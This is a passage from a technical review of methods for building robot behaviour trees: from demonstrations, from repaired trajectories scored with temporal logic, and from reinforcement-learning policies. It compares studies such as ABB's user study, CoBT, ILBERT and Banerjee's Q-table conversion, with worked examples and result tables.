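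Gustavsson and colleagues also changed how the planner runs. The original planner expands a condition only when it fails during execution, which can stop a real robot in the middle of a job. They instead run the planner in a simulator that makes every leaf fail once, so the tree also gets a recovery for conditions that happened to be true at the start. This makes the tree larger. To limit its size, they give each skill a cost and keep only the lowest-cost way to achieve each condition, which removes the alternatives that the original algorithm would have tried.

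| Task | Nodes in the learned tree | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a cube in a box | 16 | The box moves |
| Stack cubes into two towers | 101 | The base and the stacking order vary |
| Towers of Hanoi with three cubes | 113 | The same action occurs in two contexts |
| Place cubes at set positions in a large box | 603 | Many orders are equally good |

The learned trees solved all four tasks with demonstrations from a user who knew the system, but the researchers gave no trial counts. The tree has 603 nodes because the few demonstrations happened to share the same order for some steps, and that order became a precondition even where it didn't matter. The researchers' criticism of BT-Espresso could also apply to a tree this large. They propose a display that collapses subtrees and suggest using demonstrated subtasks as a starting point for genetic programming.

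### What non-experts demonstrated

Fourteen ABB employees, none of whom knew the learning algorithm, then demonstrated how to build a tower of three cubes and put a fourth cube in a box. Each gave three demonstrations, and the researchers ran each resulting tree five times. They removed the data from two people who had misunderstood the task or tried to trick the system.

Seven of the other twelve people got trees that succeeded every time. Five of the seven had demonstrated consistently. The other two had mixed the two parts of the task or moved the base of the tower first, which made their trees larger.

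Four participants got lower success rates because they chose the wrong label. Three of them stacked the cubes with "drop". The tree therefore accepted a cube within the looser tolerance, and if the tower collapsed into a heap of neighbouring cubes, the robot treated it as built and didn't repair it. The fourth used "place" for the cube in the box, and the cube often came to rest outside the 5 cm limit. These users fixed all four trees by changing the labels after they saw the robot run.

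The remaining participant's tree failed because a clustering error attached the tower to the frame of the cube in the box. When that cube moved, the robot tried to move the tower's base to match and collided with it. Adding other people's demonstrations to this participant's and requiring more points per cluster corrected the frame.

With only five runs per tree, a robot that fails 45% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all of them. The researchers treat the rates as only an indication, partly because errors in the vision system affected them. The causes of failure are more informative, because in four of the five unsuccessful cases the planner did exactly what the labels specified.

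### One continuous demonstration

*CoBT* (Jain, Long and colleagues, 2024) is designed to learn from a single demonstration without asking the user to name any action. A person guides the arm through the task in one go. The software cuts the recording where the gripper's speed changes and ignores any piece in which neither the speed nor the state changed. It describes the state with three variables: whether the gripper is open, whether it is near the object, and whether the object is near another object or at its goal. "Near" means within 5 cm.

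The variables that changed during a piece of the demonstration become that action's effects. An effect that still holds at the end of the next piece also becomes a precondition of the next action. For a drawer, the pieces are approaching the handle, gripping it, pulling, letting go and moving away. The effects of pulling are that the drawer is at its goal and the gripper is still near the handle. The software then nests the actions. Each level is a selector that checks an action's effects and, if any does not hold, runs a sequence of the tree built so far followed by that action.

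The tree has the structure that backward chaining produces, but its plan is the demonstrated order of actions rather than the result of a planner's search. One demonstration can't show that another order would also work, so the tree keeps the demonstrated one.

CoBT also learns the movements, as dynamic movement primitives. Such a primitive works like a damped spring that pulls the arm from its position x to a goal g, with an added push that gives the path its demonstrated shape. In simplified form, the equation is

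τv̇ = K(g − x) − Dv + F(s)

where v is the velocity, τ sets the duration, K and D are the stiffness and damping, and F is the push. F depends on a phase s that decays towards zero as the movement proceeds, and learning means choosing the weights in F that reproduce the recorded path. Since g is a separate number, the arm can follow a similar path to a new goal.

The researchers tested seven tasks on a UR5e arm, using motion capture to locate the objects. They changed the starting positions within an 80 by 40 cm area between trials, and in separate trials they moved objects while the robot was working.

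| Task | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Stated causes of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place | 20/20 | 20/20 | None |
| Insert a 35 mm cube in a 40 mm slot | 16/20 | 5/5 | Vision errors |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 19/20 | 5/5 | Not given separately |
| Open a drawer | 18/20 | 4/5 | Joint limits of the arm |
| Pour from one cup into another | 17/20 | 5/5 | Joint limits; collisions when pouring in the opposite direction |
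| Collect three objects in a kit | 19/20 | 5/5 | Not given separately |
| Open a drawer and put a cube in it | 19/20 | 4/5 | Joint limits |

The system succeeded in 176 of 190 trials, or 93%. The kit and the combined drawer task needed no new demonstration. The user showed the system the finished scene, and the software put existing trees in sequence with new goals. The stated causes of failure were perception, the arm's reach and the learned movements, not the tree choosing the wrong skill. When an object moved, the action's effect conditions stopped holding, so the tree repeated the action.

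Ten novices also demonstrated the pick-and-place and drawer tasks, with five trials per demonstration. The trees succeeded in 94% of the pick-and-place trials and about 87% of the drawer trials. The drawer figure excludes one demonstration that produced no usable tree because its consecutive actions had conflicting effects. Counting it as five failures would lower the rate to about 78%. In another demonstration, the software merged gripping the handle with pulling the drawer, and the tree failed in two of five trials because it could not repeat the grip separately.

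### Learning movements without a planner

Cáceres Domínguez, Schaffernicht and Stoyanov (2025), in *Beyond Predefined Actions*, also learn dynamic movement primitives from single demonstrations, but they build the tree with RE:BT-Espresso, the decision-tree method, instead of a planner. They used a camera to track a shovel as a demonstrator scooped up a tennis ball with it and carried the ball to station 1, to station 2 if station 1 was occupied, or around an obstacle to station 1.

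The software divides the demonstrated path into actions by first fitting one primitive to the whole path. It measures the mismatch with dynamic time warping, which compares two paths while allowing for differences in speed. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the software cuts the path in half and tries again on each part. Each piece that fits becomes an action, and the decision tree learns when to use it. The actions therefore don't need to be predefined, but the conditions do. The researchers chose four: whether the ball's starting place, station 1 and station 2 are each occupied, and whether there is an obstacle.

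| Test on a Franka arm | Successes | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry to station 1 | 21/25 | The ball bounced off the station's edge |
| Carry to station 2 | 25/25 | None |
| Carry to station 1 around the obstacle | 25/25 | None |
| Combined tree, with the situation changing during the first movement | 59/60 | Cause not given |
| Combined tree with an added recovery behaviour, after the ball fell | 20/20 | None |

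The researchers traced the four bounces to the marker on the shovel. During the demonstration, the camera measured the marker's angle slightly wrong, and the robot then reproduced that wrong angle almost exactly.

The 59 successes show that the tree can switch between demonstrated operations, for example when station 1 fills up while the robot is scooping. The researchers did not test changes during later movements because the robot could then only stop. The 20 successes with a fallen ball required a person to add a sweeping behaviour and a condition that checks whether the shovel holds the ball. A backward-chained tree would usually contain that condition, since holding an object is a precondition of placing it. The decision tree had no variable for this, and would not have needed one in the original demonstrations.

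### When the description of a skill is wrong

The robot handles moved boxes, disturbed cubes and help from colleagues through the same mechanism, which works only as well as the table of preconditions and effects. *CABTO* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties that such a table should have. The table is complete for a set of tasks if a planner can solve every task, assuming the table is accurate. It is consistent if it lists every precondition that each skill needs and each skill's real effects match the listed ones exactly. If a table is complete but inconsistent, the planner produces a tree for every task, but some of those trees fail on the robot.

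In one of their examples, the description of a skill for putting an object in a container omits that the container must be open. The plan then does not include opening the lid, and the robot pushes the object against it. In another, the description of a skill for moving an object does not delete the object's old location. The planner then represents the object as being in two places at once and can fail to detect that moving it undoes an earlier goal.

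Cai and colleagues used a vision-language model to correct five such descriptions, with ten attempts at each in simulation. The model received either no feedback from the robot's attempts or feedback from up to three rounds.

| Error in the description | Corrected without feedback | Corrected with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container must be open | 40% | 80% |
| Lower block must have nothing on top | 30% | 70% |
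| Second arm must also hold the box | 80% | 90% |
| Object listed as within reach without a check | 50% | 90% |
| Old location not deleted | 20% | 40% |

The experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may do better. The ranking is still useful because a closed lid is visible in a photograph of the failed attempt, whereas an outdated location appears only in the description.

In *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024) added missing preconditions in a similar way. In their example, a robot fails to grasp a blue cube because a red cube is on top of it. From the error message, a language model generates the precondition that nothing is on the blue cube. The planner expands this into a subtree that removes the red cube, and the subtree stays in the tree for next time. The model generated the right preconditions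 in all ten runs of each of the ten scenarios. The researchers say that the planner will always solve the task if its information is correct, but that supplying this information takes substantial engineering work. In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) repeat the point and add that some information will always be missing.

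Other researchers try to learn more of the table from the demonstrations. *Symskill* (2025) learns predicates, skill descriptions and skills together from recordings not divided into steps. It clusters the end points of movements relative to other objects, as Gustavsson and colleagues do, but turns each cluster into a new predicate. It assumes that at most one object moves with the gripper at a time. *Video-to-BT* (2025) starts from video demonstrations.

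A learned table can still contain wrong effects, and some of them won't trigger an error message. A missing precondition often makes a skill fail, and a repair program can use that failure. But when the three ABB employees stacked cubes with "drop", the goal condition returned success even though the tower was in a heap, so the tree reported success and no repair would have started.

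## Repairing what flawed demonstrations leave out

People who teach a robot usually show the task going well, so their recordings contain few failures or recoveries. In the ABB study, four users corrected their labels only after watching the robot run the finished tree. Later researchers built such corrections into the learning method. In one approach, the robot stops and asks when it reaches a state that nobody demonstrated. In another, a program corrects the recordings before training, using a formal description of what a good trajectory does.

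### Learning ranges from video

*Interactively learning behavior trees from imperfect human demonstrations* (Scherf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) presents ILBERT, a system that builds its tree by backward chaining, as the ABB system did. ILBERT learns its table of preconditions and effects from video, whereas the ABB engineers wrote theirs by hand.

A depth camera films a person doing the whole task, usually three times. Software tracks the wrist, thumb and index finger, along with printed markers on the objects. A classifier then uses each video frame, together with the five before and the five after it, to assign the frame to one of the actions engineers had already programmed on the robot, such as "move to trash" or "grasp trash".

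ILBERT describes the state with six distances, including wrist to trash, thumb to index finger, and trashcan to lid. For each action, it discards the most extreme values of each distance and uses the range of the rest as a precondition. It takes the range for an effect from the action's last three frames, but only if the change in that distance seems intentional. It estimates this from how far the distance changes, for how many frames, and how much its final value varies between demonstrations. For example, a hand that always ends 4 cm from the trash was probably meant to get close to it, while a change that leaves scattered final distances is probably a side effect.

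Suppose the wrist starts 30, 34 and 38 cm from the trash in the three demonstrations. The behaviour tree then allows "move to trash" only from within about 38 cm. If the wrist starts at 45 cm, the precondition fails, and the robot stops and asks. A decision tree would have chosen a skill anyway, without signalling that the state was new.

The detector checks each distance separately, so it misses a combination that nobody demonstrated if each value is within its range. It also misses anything not reflected in the six distances, such as a trashcan that is already full.

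### What the user can change

The robot's question appears on a tablet, and the answer determines which part of the tree the software edits.

| What fails | What the user says | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A precondition | The planned action is right | Widens the precondition |
| A precondition | Another known action is right | Widens the effect range that kept the tree from moving on |
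| A precondition | No demonstrated action helps | Records new demonstrations and puts a new subtree in place of the failed condition |
| An effect, after the action has ended | The action succeeded | Widens the effect range |

When the software widens a range, it sets the new limit 10% beyond the current value. In the example, a value of 45 cm gives a limit of 49.5 cm. Without this margin, small tracking errors would keep triggering the same question.

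The published rule never narrows a range, so a mistaken "yes" is hard to undo. Suppose the lid is on the trashcan and the user confirms that "move to trash" is the right action. The software then accepts a closed lid as a normal starting state for that action, and the check no longer catches a problem it had correctly detected.

### What people demonstrated

Before the main study, Scherf and colleagues asked 22 people to demonstrate throwing away an empty drinks carton. Each person did it three times and was told to vary the demonstrations, but not how. Nine people changed how they grasped or released the carton, and seven changed the path of their hand. Five did not vary anything on purpose, because they forgot or did not know what to vary. One deliberately bumped the carton against the trashcan to show the robot where it was.

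Asking the 22 people for variation did not produce the variation the robot needed. Only four used the lid, so a tree learned from anyone else's recordings would fail as soon as someone closed the trashcan. Ten said they had performed the task the way they expected a robot to do it.

### The study with 20 users

In the main study, 20 people each demonstrated the same task three times to a Franka Emika Panda arm. Most had little or no experience with robots. The robot ran the learned tree while the participant answered its questions, then ran the corrected tree.

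| Stage | Participants, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| The software built a tree from the video | 10 |
| The software built a tree when researchers labelled the actions by hand | 14 |
| The robot finished the task in both runs, with the user's help | 20 |

Most of the problems arose before the tree was built. Tracking failed in 11 of the 60 recordings, three of them because one participant wore long sleeves. In seven more, the tracking was correct but the classifier chose wrong labels. Even with hand-made labels, the software failed for six people. For five of them, it did not recognise the closing of the fingers as an effect of grasping, so the tree had no grasping action.

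Participants without a tree of their own continued with a ready-made one. The 20 successes show that the dialogue can get a robot through the task, but in half of them the starting tree did not come from the participant. The study included no run without help, so it doesn't measure how well the corrected trees worked alone.

In the trees that ILBERT built, users changed an average of 4.67 preconditions and 1.89 effects in the first run, and 1.78 and 0.11 in the second. Many of the first-run corrections had little to do with situations missing from the demonstrations. In seven of the ten trees, "move to trash" failed because the tree had learned distances from human movements. The robot first goes to a point above the carton, which put its gripper further away than the demonstrators' hands had been.

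The errors in the second run are more worrying. According to Scherf and colleagues' counts for each condition, the second run needed 16 changes to preconditions, five of them from one user who confused "move to trash" with "move to trashcan". The same precondition kept failing until that user noticed the mistake. The goal condition did not improve, needing five changes in each run, and each change also loosened the tree's test for whether the job is done. The ABB users' loose "drop" label caused the same kind of problem.

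The researchers excluded three participants who gave inconsistent answers on a standard questionnaire, and the remaining participants rated the system positively. The lowest average was for efficiency, at 0.83 on a scale from −3 to 3. Users had to press a button to restart the task after every correction.

Scherf and colleagues showed two other abilities by example only. When someone took the carton out of the gripper and put it back at the start, the robot went back for it. The paper gives the tick rate as 0.1 Hz, or one tick every ten seconds. If that isn't a misprint, the robot could take several seconds to react. The researchers also taught a tree to remove the lid by demonstrating only that part of the task. The robot already had skills for moving the lid, and they had trained the classifier on recordings that included the lid. This shows that a tree can gain a new branch, which is easier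 than gaining a new skill.

### Scoring a trajectory

Correcting the recordings themselves first requires a way to describe what is wrong with them. *Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a specification language for this. A program uses a temporal behaviour tree to score a finished recording, not to control a robot. The tree has the usual sequence, selector and parallel nodes, but each leaf holds a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "eventually near point A" or "always outside the obstacle".

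The score, called robustness, starts from a number for each condition. For "within 0.5 m of A" that number is 0.5 minus the distance to A, so it is negative when the robot is too far away. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time and "always" takes the smallest. A sequence tries every point at which it could cut the recording σ in two, and keeps the best:

ρ(Seq(T₁, T₂), σ) = maxᵤ min(ρ(T₁, σ up to u), ρ(T₂, σ after u))

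Take a robot that has to get within 0.5 m of A and then within 0.5 m of B.

| Step | Distance to A (m) | Score for A | Distance to B (m) | Score for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Cutting after step 3 gives 0.2 for the first part and −0.2 for the second, so the sequence scores −0.2. No other cut scores higher. The robot reached A with 0.2 m to spare and missed B by 0.2 m. This division of the recording among the leaves is called a segmentation, and it shows which part of the task went wrong.

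This sequence is more lenient than the reactive sequence that runs on a robot, because it needs A to be reached only once, before the cut, and does not check it again. If a robot grasps a cube and drops it, and a person then puts it on the table, the recording still satisfies "eventually cube in hand, then eventually cube on table".

Schirmer and colleagues applied the method to flawed human flights from an earlier experiment, in which 13 people each tried 25 times to fly a simulated drone past two obstacles, through six waypoints and on to an end point. The segmentation split every flight into seven parts, whereas a single score for the whole flight would have shown only that most flights failed. Most people managed the first part, but few managed the second, where an obstacle stood next to the waypoint. People usually got through the next four parts and then consistently failed the last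 one.

### Repairing a trajectory

Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees*, use the score to correct the trajectory. Their program searches for a new trajectory that satisfies the specification, obeys a model of how the vehicle moves, and stays as close as possible to the original. In the example above, it would move the end of the path 0.2 m towards B and adjust earlier positions where needed to make this physically possible.

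The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables encode choices, such as where to cut the sequence or at which step to reach B. Their number grows with the square of the recording's length. The 2025 paper offers two ways to avoid most of them:

- Incremental repair uses the segmentation to correct only the parts that fail, and widens the repair if a correction disturbs a neighbouring part.
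- Landmark repair makes each choice in advance, by picking the moment when the recording came closest to meeting the requirement. In the example, it would demand that the robot be near B at step 5. What remains is an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. If it has no solution, the program tries another landmark.

The researchers tested both on a simulated drone landing on a ship. The full encoding ran out of memory, and even with a simplified specification it took 2,200 seconds on a recording thinned to 1,014 entries. Incremental repair took about 30 seconds with the real specification. Landmark repair succeeded in 362 seconds on the original recording of more than 25,000 entries.

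A repair does not always exist. The corrected trajectory must have the same length as the original, so a recording in which the pilot ran out of time may be impossible to repair. The motion model must also be linear, so the researchers had to simplify the helicopter's dynamics. The repaired landing satisfies the specification in that simplified model, but they did not fly it.

### Training on the repaired demonstrations

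In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) were the first to train a policy on such repairs. The policy is a neural network. The temporal behaviour tree guides its training but does not run on the robot.

1. The program checks every demonstration against the specification and repairs the ones that violate it.
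2. It pools all positions from the resulting trajectories. For any position p, let d(p) be the distance to the nearest pooled position.
3. It computes a potential F(p) = α·exp(−d(p)) − β·[d(p) > ε], where the bracket is 1 if the robot has strayed further than ε and 0 otherwise.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trains the policy with the reward r′ = r + γF(p′) − F(p), where p′ is the next position and γ discounts future rewards. The basic reward r comes from a monitor that scores the robot's behaviour against the same specification.

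With the paper's settings α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, a robot that reduces its distance to the pooled positions from 0.5 m to 0.1 m earns a bonus of about 0.12, if both distances are below ε. It loses roughly the same amount by moving back, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Puranic and colleagues rely on a 1999 proof that bonuses of this form do not change which policy is best. The bonuses only make that policy easier to find.

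The demonstrations came from trained software agents. For the grid world, the researchers recorded an agent at different stages of its training, so the early demonstrations were poor. For the two navigation tasks, they used an agent trained without a penalty for collisions. Each task had 50 demonstrations, and each repair took less than three seconds.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
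| Reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles | PPO with a reward only for success | Faster learning and a better final result |
| One simulated car reaches a goal among hazards | PPO with an expert-designed reward | Both 100% successful, with similar collision costs |
| Two simulated robots cover two goals among hazards | PPO with an expert-designed reward | Both 100% successful, with 47% lower collision costs for the new method |

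The navigation tasks also included a baseline with a separate network for avoiding costs. The 47% is the strongest result, but the experiment doesn't show that the repairs caused it, because the new method differs from the expert-reward baseline in both its basic reward and its potential. The paper doesn't report a run that computed the potential from the unrepaired demonstrations, which would have isolated the effect of the repairs. The layouts also changed from episode to episode, so a position that was safe in one could lie inside an obstacle in another. Puranic and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

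*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026), a separate, concurrent project, trains an agent from a specification without demonstrations. It uses a temporal behaviour tree as the reward and derives a training schedule from the tree, so that the agent practises single leaves before combinations. On a grid task with obstacles, 85% of runs satisfied the specification, against 74% for a similar reward without the schedule. In continuous movement around hazards, the figures were 64% and 0%. On simpler tasks the schedule made no difference. Puranic and colleagues used different tasks, so comparing their results with the 64% would not show how much demonstrations add.

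Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also point out that using the score as a reward can favour a policy that sometimes fails. A policy that meets the specification with a margin of 1 in 90% of runs and barely violates it in the rest has an average score of about 0.9, while a policy that always meets it with a margin of 0.5 averages only 0.5. Their own additions cannot remove this problem in settings with random outcomes.

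### When the person or the specification is wrong

| | ILBERT | Trajectory repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies the missing knowledge | The user, by answering questions | The engineer who writes the specification and the motion model |
| When | While the robot runs | Before training |
| What the method produces | An edited behaviour tree | A neural network |
| Tested with | 20 people and a real arm, on one task | Software agents in simulation, on three tasks |

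A wrong answer to ILBERT affects one range in one tree, and the user may notice the mistake. One participant who mixed up two actions, for example, kept getting the same question. An engineer can also inspect the tree afterwards for ranges that are too wide.

An error in the specification can affect training and evaluation as well as repair. If the specification doesn't mention the lid, the program won't repair a demonstration in which the carton lands on top of a closed trashcan, and the monitor will then reward the robot for doing the same. If the researchers also measure success by that specification, the policy can reach 100% and the results won't show the error. If the specification is too strict, the program will change demonstrations that were fine.

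Both methods still require someone to think of the right quantities. ILBERT can detect a closed lid only because its designers included the distance between lid and trashcan among the six. A specification can include the lid only if a sensor or simulator reports it.

Trajectory repair and ILBERT differ most in when the failure happens. Trajectory repair deals with failures that are already in the recordings, and later training can take place in simulation. With ILBERT, the robot must first fail or at least get stuck. A failed precondition may cause only a pause, since the robot can stop before it acts. But ILBERT checks an effect after the action has ended, when the carton may already be on the floor. A runtime monitor on a deployed robot has the same limit if it checks an outcome that sensors can detect only afterwards. Asking the user is therefore a reasonable way to teach a robot to handle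 an empty carton, but a poor way to teach it to handle a full glass.

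## Turning a policy learned from rewards into a tree

A robot that learns by trial and error needs no demonstrator, so flawed demonstrations are not a problem, but it can learn only from the situations it encounters. In *Autonomous Acquisition of Behavior Trees for Robot Control* (2018), Banerjee used rewards to teach a simulated delivery robot which of its hand-coded skills to run, then converted the learned policy into a behaviour tree. This tree controls the robot, and no engineer has to write a first version of it. Puranic and colleagues also trained on rewards, but their policy remained a neural network, and they used a tree only to score it.

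### The task and the rewards

The robot is an iRobot Create 2, a small wheeled base, simulated in Gazebo. It collects packages at A, delivers them to B and recharges at C. It has four skills: go to A, go to B, go to the charger, and dock. Six predicates describe its situation. Two are "carrying a package" and "battery low", which is true at or below 25% charge. The other four, one per skill, record which skill succeeded last.

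| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The robot completes the trip to A | +1 |
| The robot completes the trip to B | +2 |
| The battery runs out, which ends the episode | −5 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

The robot learns by tabular Q-learning. The table has a row for each combination of predicates and a column for each skill. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the robot runs skill a in situation s and chooses the best skill from then on. Whenever a predicate changes, the robot has reached a new situation s′ and corrects the entry it has just used:

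Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the entry for "go to B" while carrying a package is still 0. The robot delivers the package and earns 2, and the highest entry in its new situation is 1. The entry for "go to B" rises to 0.5 × (2 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.45. After enough trips, the policy is to use the skill with the highest entry in each row.

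Going to the charger and docking both fall under "anything else", so they receive a small penalty. The robot still learns to charge because a flat battery brings a penalty of 5 and ends the run, which prevents any further deliveries.

### A selector over guarded skills

Many trees can express the same policy, so a search that edits trees step by step can waste time on equivalent ones. Banerjee avoids this by fixing the tree's shape in advance. In this canonical form, the root is a selector and each child is a sequence of one guard and one skill, so only the guards have to be learned.

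Deeper trees often reduce to this shape. For example, a sequence may test C₁ and then run a selector that tests C₂ and, if C₂ is false, runs a skill if C₃ holds. The skill runs exactly when C₁ and C₃ are true and C₂ is false, so that combination becomes its guard. In a memory sequence of two skills, the guards are "first skill not done" and "first skill done", which is why the robot needs the four predicates about past successes. The reduction does not cover parallel nodes, and Banerjee claims only that it works for many useful trees.

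A selector gives priority to the child on its left, but Banerjee proves that for any order of the skills, some set of guards reproduces the optimal tree's behaviour. The learner therefore doesn't need to search through the possible orders, of which there are 24 for four skills and 720 for six.

A skill's guard depends on the skill's position in the tree. For example, the optimal tree might have "recharge" first, with the guard "battery low", and "deliver" second, with a guard that is always true. If "deliver" has to come first, its guard must exclude the cases that "recharge" should handle, so it becomes "battery not low".

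| Battery | Optimal tree | Order swapped, guards unchanged | Order swapped, guard of "deliver" adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Recharge | Deliver | Recharge |
| Not low | Deliver | Deliver | Deliver |

The proof extends this by adding one skill at a time at the right-hand end, with the guard t′ that the skill has in the optimal tree. Every skill to the right of the new one in the optimal tree then gets the extra condition "and not t′". Nobody knows the optimal guards before learning, so the formula can't be used to calculate them, and they come from the Q-table instead. Each row of the table has one best skill, so the rows for different skills never overlap, and guards built from those rows work in any order.

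The two trees are not equivalent if a skill fails while its guard is true. For example, if the charger is blocked, "recharge" returns failure. The selector in the optimal tree then tries "deliver", which is always allowed. In the reordered tree, "deliver" requires a battery that isn't low, so nothing runs. The proof does not cover this case because it assigns a state to the higher-priority skill even if that skill fails there, whereas a selector would try the next skill.

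### From the table to a readable tree

Learning in the small task produced these guards:

| Skill | Learned guard |
| --- | --- |
| Go to A | Battery not low, not carrying |
| Go to B | Battery not low, carrying |
| Go to charger | Battery low, "go to charger" not done |
| Dock | Battery low, "go to charger" done |

A conversion algorithm then looks for structures that a human programmer might have used:

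1. Find two skills whose guards contain opposite conditions, so that one requires c and the other requires "not c".
2. If c means "the first skill is done", join the two in a memory sequence. Any guard they share goes in front of it, once.
3. If c is any other condition, join them in a subtree that uses c to choose between them.
4. When no pairs are left, sort the subtrees by the length of their guards, shortest first, and simplify each guard in turn with the logic minimiser Espresso. The minimiser may treat combinations never seen in learning as it likes. After each subtree, add that subtree's own combinations to the free ones, because later children should never receive a tick in them.
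5. Repeat until nothing changes, and put the subtrees under a selector.

"Go to charger" and "dock" match step 2 and share the guard "battery low". Their subtree comes first, so later guards don't need to exclude states with a low battery. The guard for "go to A" therefore drops "battery not low" and keeps only "not carrying". When the algorithm reaches "go to B", that action needs no condition.

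- Selector
  - Sequence
    - Battery low?
    - Memory sequence
      - Go to charger
      - Dock
  - Sequence
    - Not carrying a package?
    - Go to A
  - Go to B

The canonical tree tested eight conditions and this one tests two. An engineer would probably have written much the same thing by hand.

The large task adds a barrier between A and B, two skills (wall-following and wandering), and three predicates that indicate whether A, B and C are in view. The algorithm again produced a compact tree. Wall-following has no guard condition in this tree, so the robot follows a wall whenever no other branch applies.

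### The combinations that learning never reached

Six predicates have 64 combinations, and learning covered 10 of them. In the large task, it covered 61 of 2,048, or 3%. The minimiser treated the rest as don't-care states and assigned them to whichever skill made the guards shortest, regardless of whether that skill was safe.

Banerjee explains the gaps in the small task by saying that the unseen combinations are impossible. Most are impossible by definition. Only one skill can be the last to succeed, so at most one of the four "done" predicates can be true, which rules out 44 of the 64 combinations. Learning covered ten of the remaining 20. The paper doesn't list them, but the way the simulator works suggests which ten are missing. Each row below stands for two combinations.

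| Last skill to succeed | Reading that doesn't fit | What could cause it | What the final tree does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to A | Not carrying | Loading failed | Waits at A |
| Go to B | Carrying | Unloading failed | Waits at B |
| Go to charger | Battery not low | The reading hovers around 25% | Resumes deliveries |
| Dock | Battery low | The charger is broken | Docks again |
| None yet | Carrying | The robot restarted during a delivery | Goes to B |

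In the first, second and last rows, a low battery would send the robot to the charger instead. None of these situations would be unusual for a real robot. Counted the same way, the large task has 224 combinations that the "done" predicates allow, of which 61 were seen, although the layout of the room probably rules out some of the others.

The paper's own example of an impossible combination is "docking done and battery low". In the simulator, docking refills the battery instantly, so the two never occur together. With a broken charger, the final tree would behave as follows:

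1. The robot reaches the charger, and "dock" connects it and returns success. The memory sequence has finished, so it will start again from its first child.
2. No current flows. At the next tick "battery low?" succeeds again.
3. "Go to charger" succeeds at once, because the robot is already there, and "dock" runs again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the battery is empty.

The canonical tree does the same. Its guard for "go to charger" is "battery low and 'go to charger' not done", which is true here because the last skill to succeed was "dock". A third condition, "'dock' not done", would have excluded this case. But a minimiser drops any condition that the recorded combinations don't require, so the robot's response to a broken charger is a side effect of simplifying the formula.

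Retrying may work if the contacts were dirty, but the rewards don't support retrying forever. If the battery is going to run out anyway, the robot would collect more reward by delivering packages until it stopped. An operator would probably want the robot to call for help, which is not among the four skills.

Even a working charger could cause trouble, because real chargers are slow. As soon as the charge rises above 25%, the "battery low?" condition fails and the tree sends the robot back to work with its battery still mostly empty.

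It would be fairly easy to break the charger in some simulated training runs, so that the case becomes an ordinary row of the table, or to leave the minimiser only the 44 combinations that the definitions exclude and decide the other ten by hand. A branch that raises an alarm when docking is done and the battery is low takes four nodes. The large task would leave up to 163 combinations to read, which is tedious but possible. The number of combinations doubles with every new predicate, so reading them all becomes impractical fairly soon.

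### What the simulation tested

The paper's evidence is two learned trees that a person can read, plus a video of the small one's policy. As long as no skill fails, the tree matches the Q-table in every combination seen, because the minimiser must preserve those combinations. The paper reports no success rates, delivery counts, number of training episodes or runs under changed conditions. The skills were also written so that they cannot fail once started properly.

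A test limited to skills that never fail would not detect one difference between the two trees. Suppose someone moves the robot away from the charger just after it arrives. The last skill to succeed is still "go to charger", so the canonical tree ticks "dock", which works only at the charger and fails. No other guard is true, so the same thing happens at every tick until the battery is empty. In the final tree, the failure makes the memory sequence start over. The selector passes that one tick to a delivery skill, and at the next tick the robot heads back to the charger. The conversion has changed the behaviour, in this case for the better.

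### Extracting trees from neural networks

A Q-table can be read row by row, but most policies trained on rewards today are neural networks, which return an action for any input, however unlike the training data. To turn a network into a tree, researchers usually run it, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to the recording, which is called distillation. The recording covers only the states that the network visited, so the don't-care problem arises again.

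*Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extracts behaviour trees from networks that play Atari games. The software searches recorded games for a key step, the one whose removal most disturbs a second network trained to reconstruct the games. Games that contain this step become plan A, a sequence of what came before the step, the step itself and what came after. The other games become plan B, and a selector tries plan A first. The software then splits each part in the same way. The group's earlier method, in *Unraveling Explainable Reinforcement Learning Using Behavior Tree Structures*, grouped states by how they change over time instead.

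The researchers scored agreement on 20 recorded trajectories of the network's own play. They also let the trees play 1,000 games with new random seeds:

| Game | Network | Extracted behaviour tree | Decision tree, for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 17.9 | 18.9 | 17.1 |
| Freeway | 29.1 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Breakout | 386.2 | 381.5 | 373.1 |
| Space Invaders | 1,911 | 1,887 | 1,801 |
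| Bowling | 41.2 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Boxing | 74.8 | 70.9 | 47.1 |

The behaviour trees kept nearly all of the networks' performance and beat the networks at Pong and Freeway. Unless those wins are noise, the trees don't always act as the networks do. The experiment tested only the variation that new seeds produce, which changes the course of a game but not its rules.

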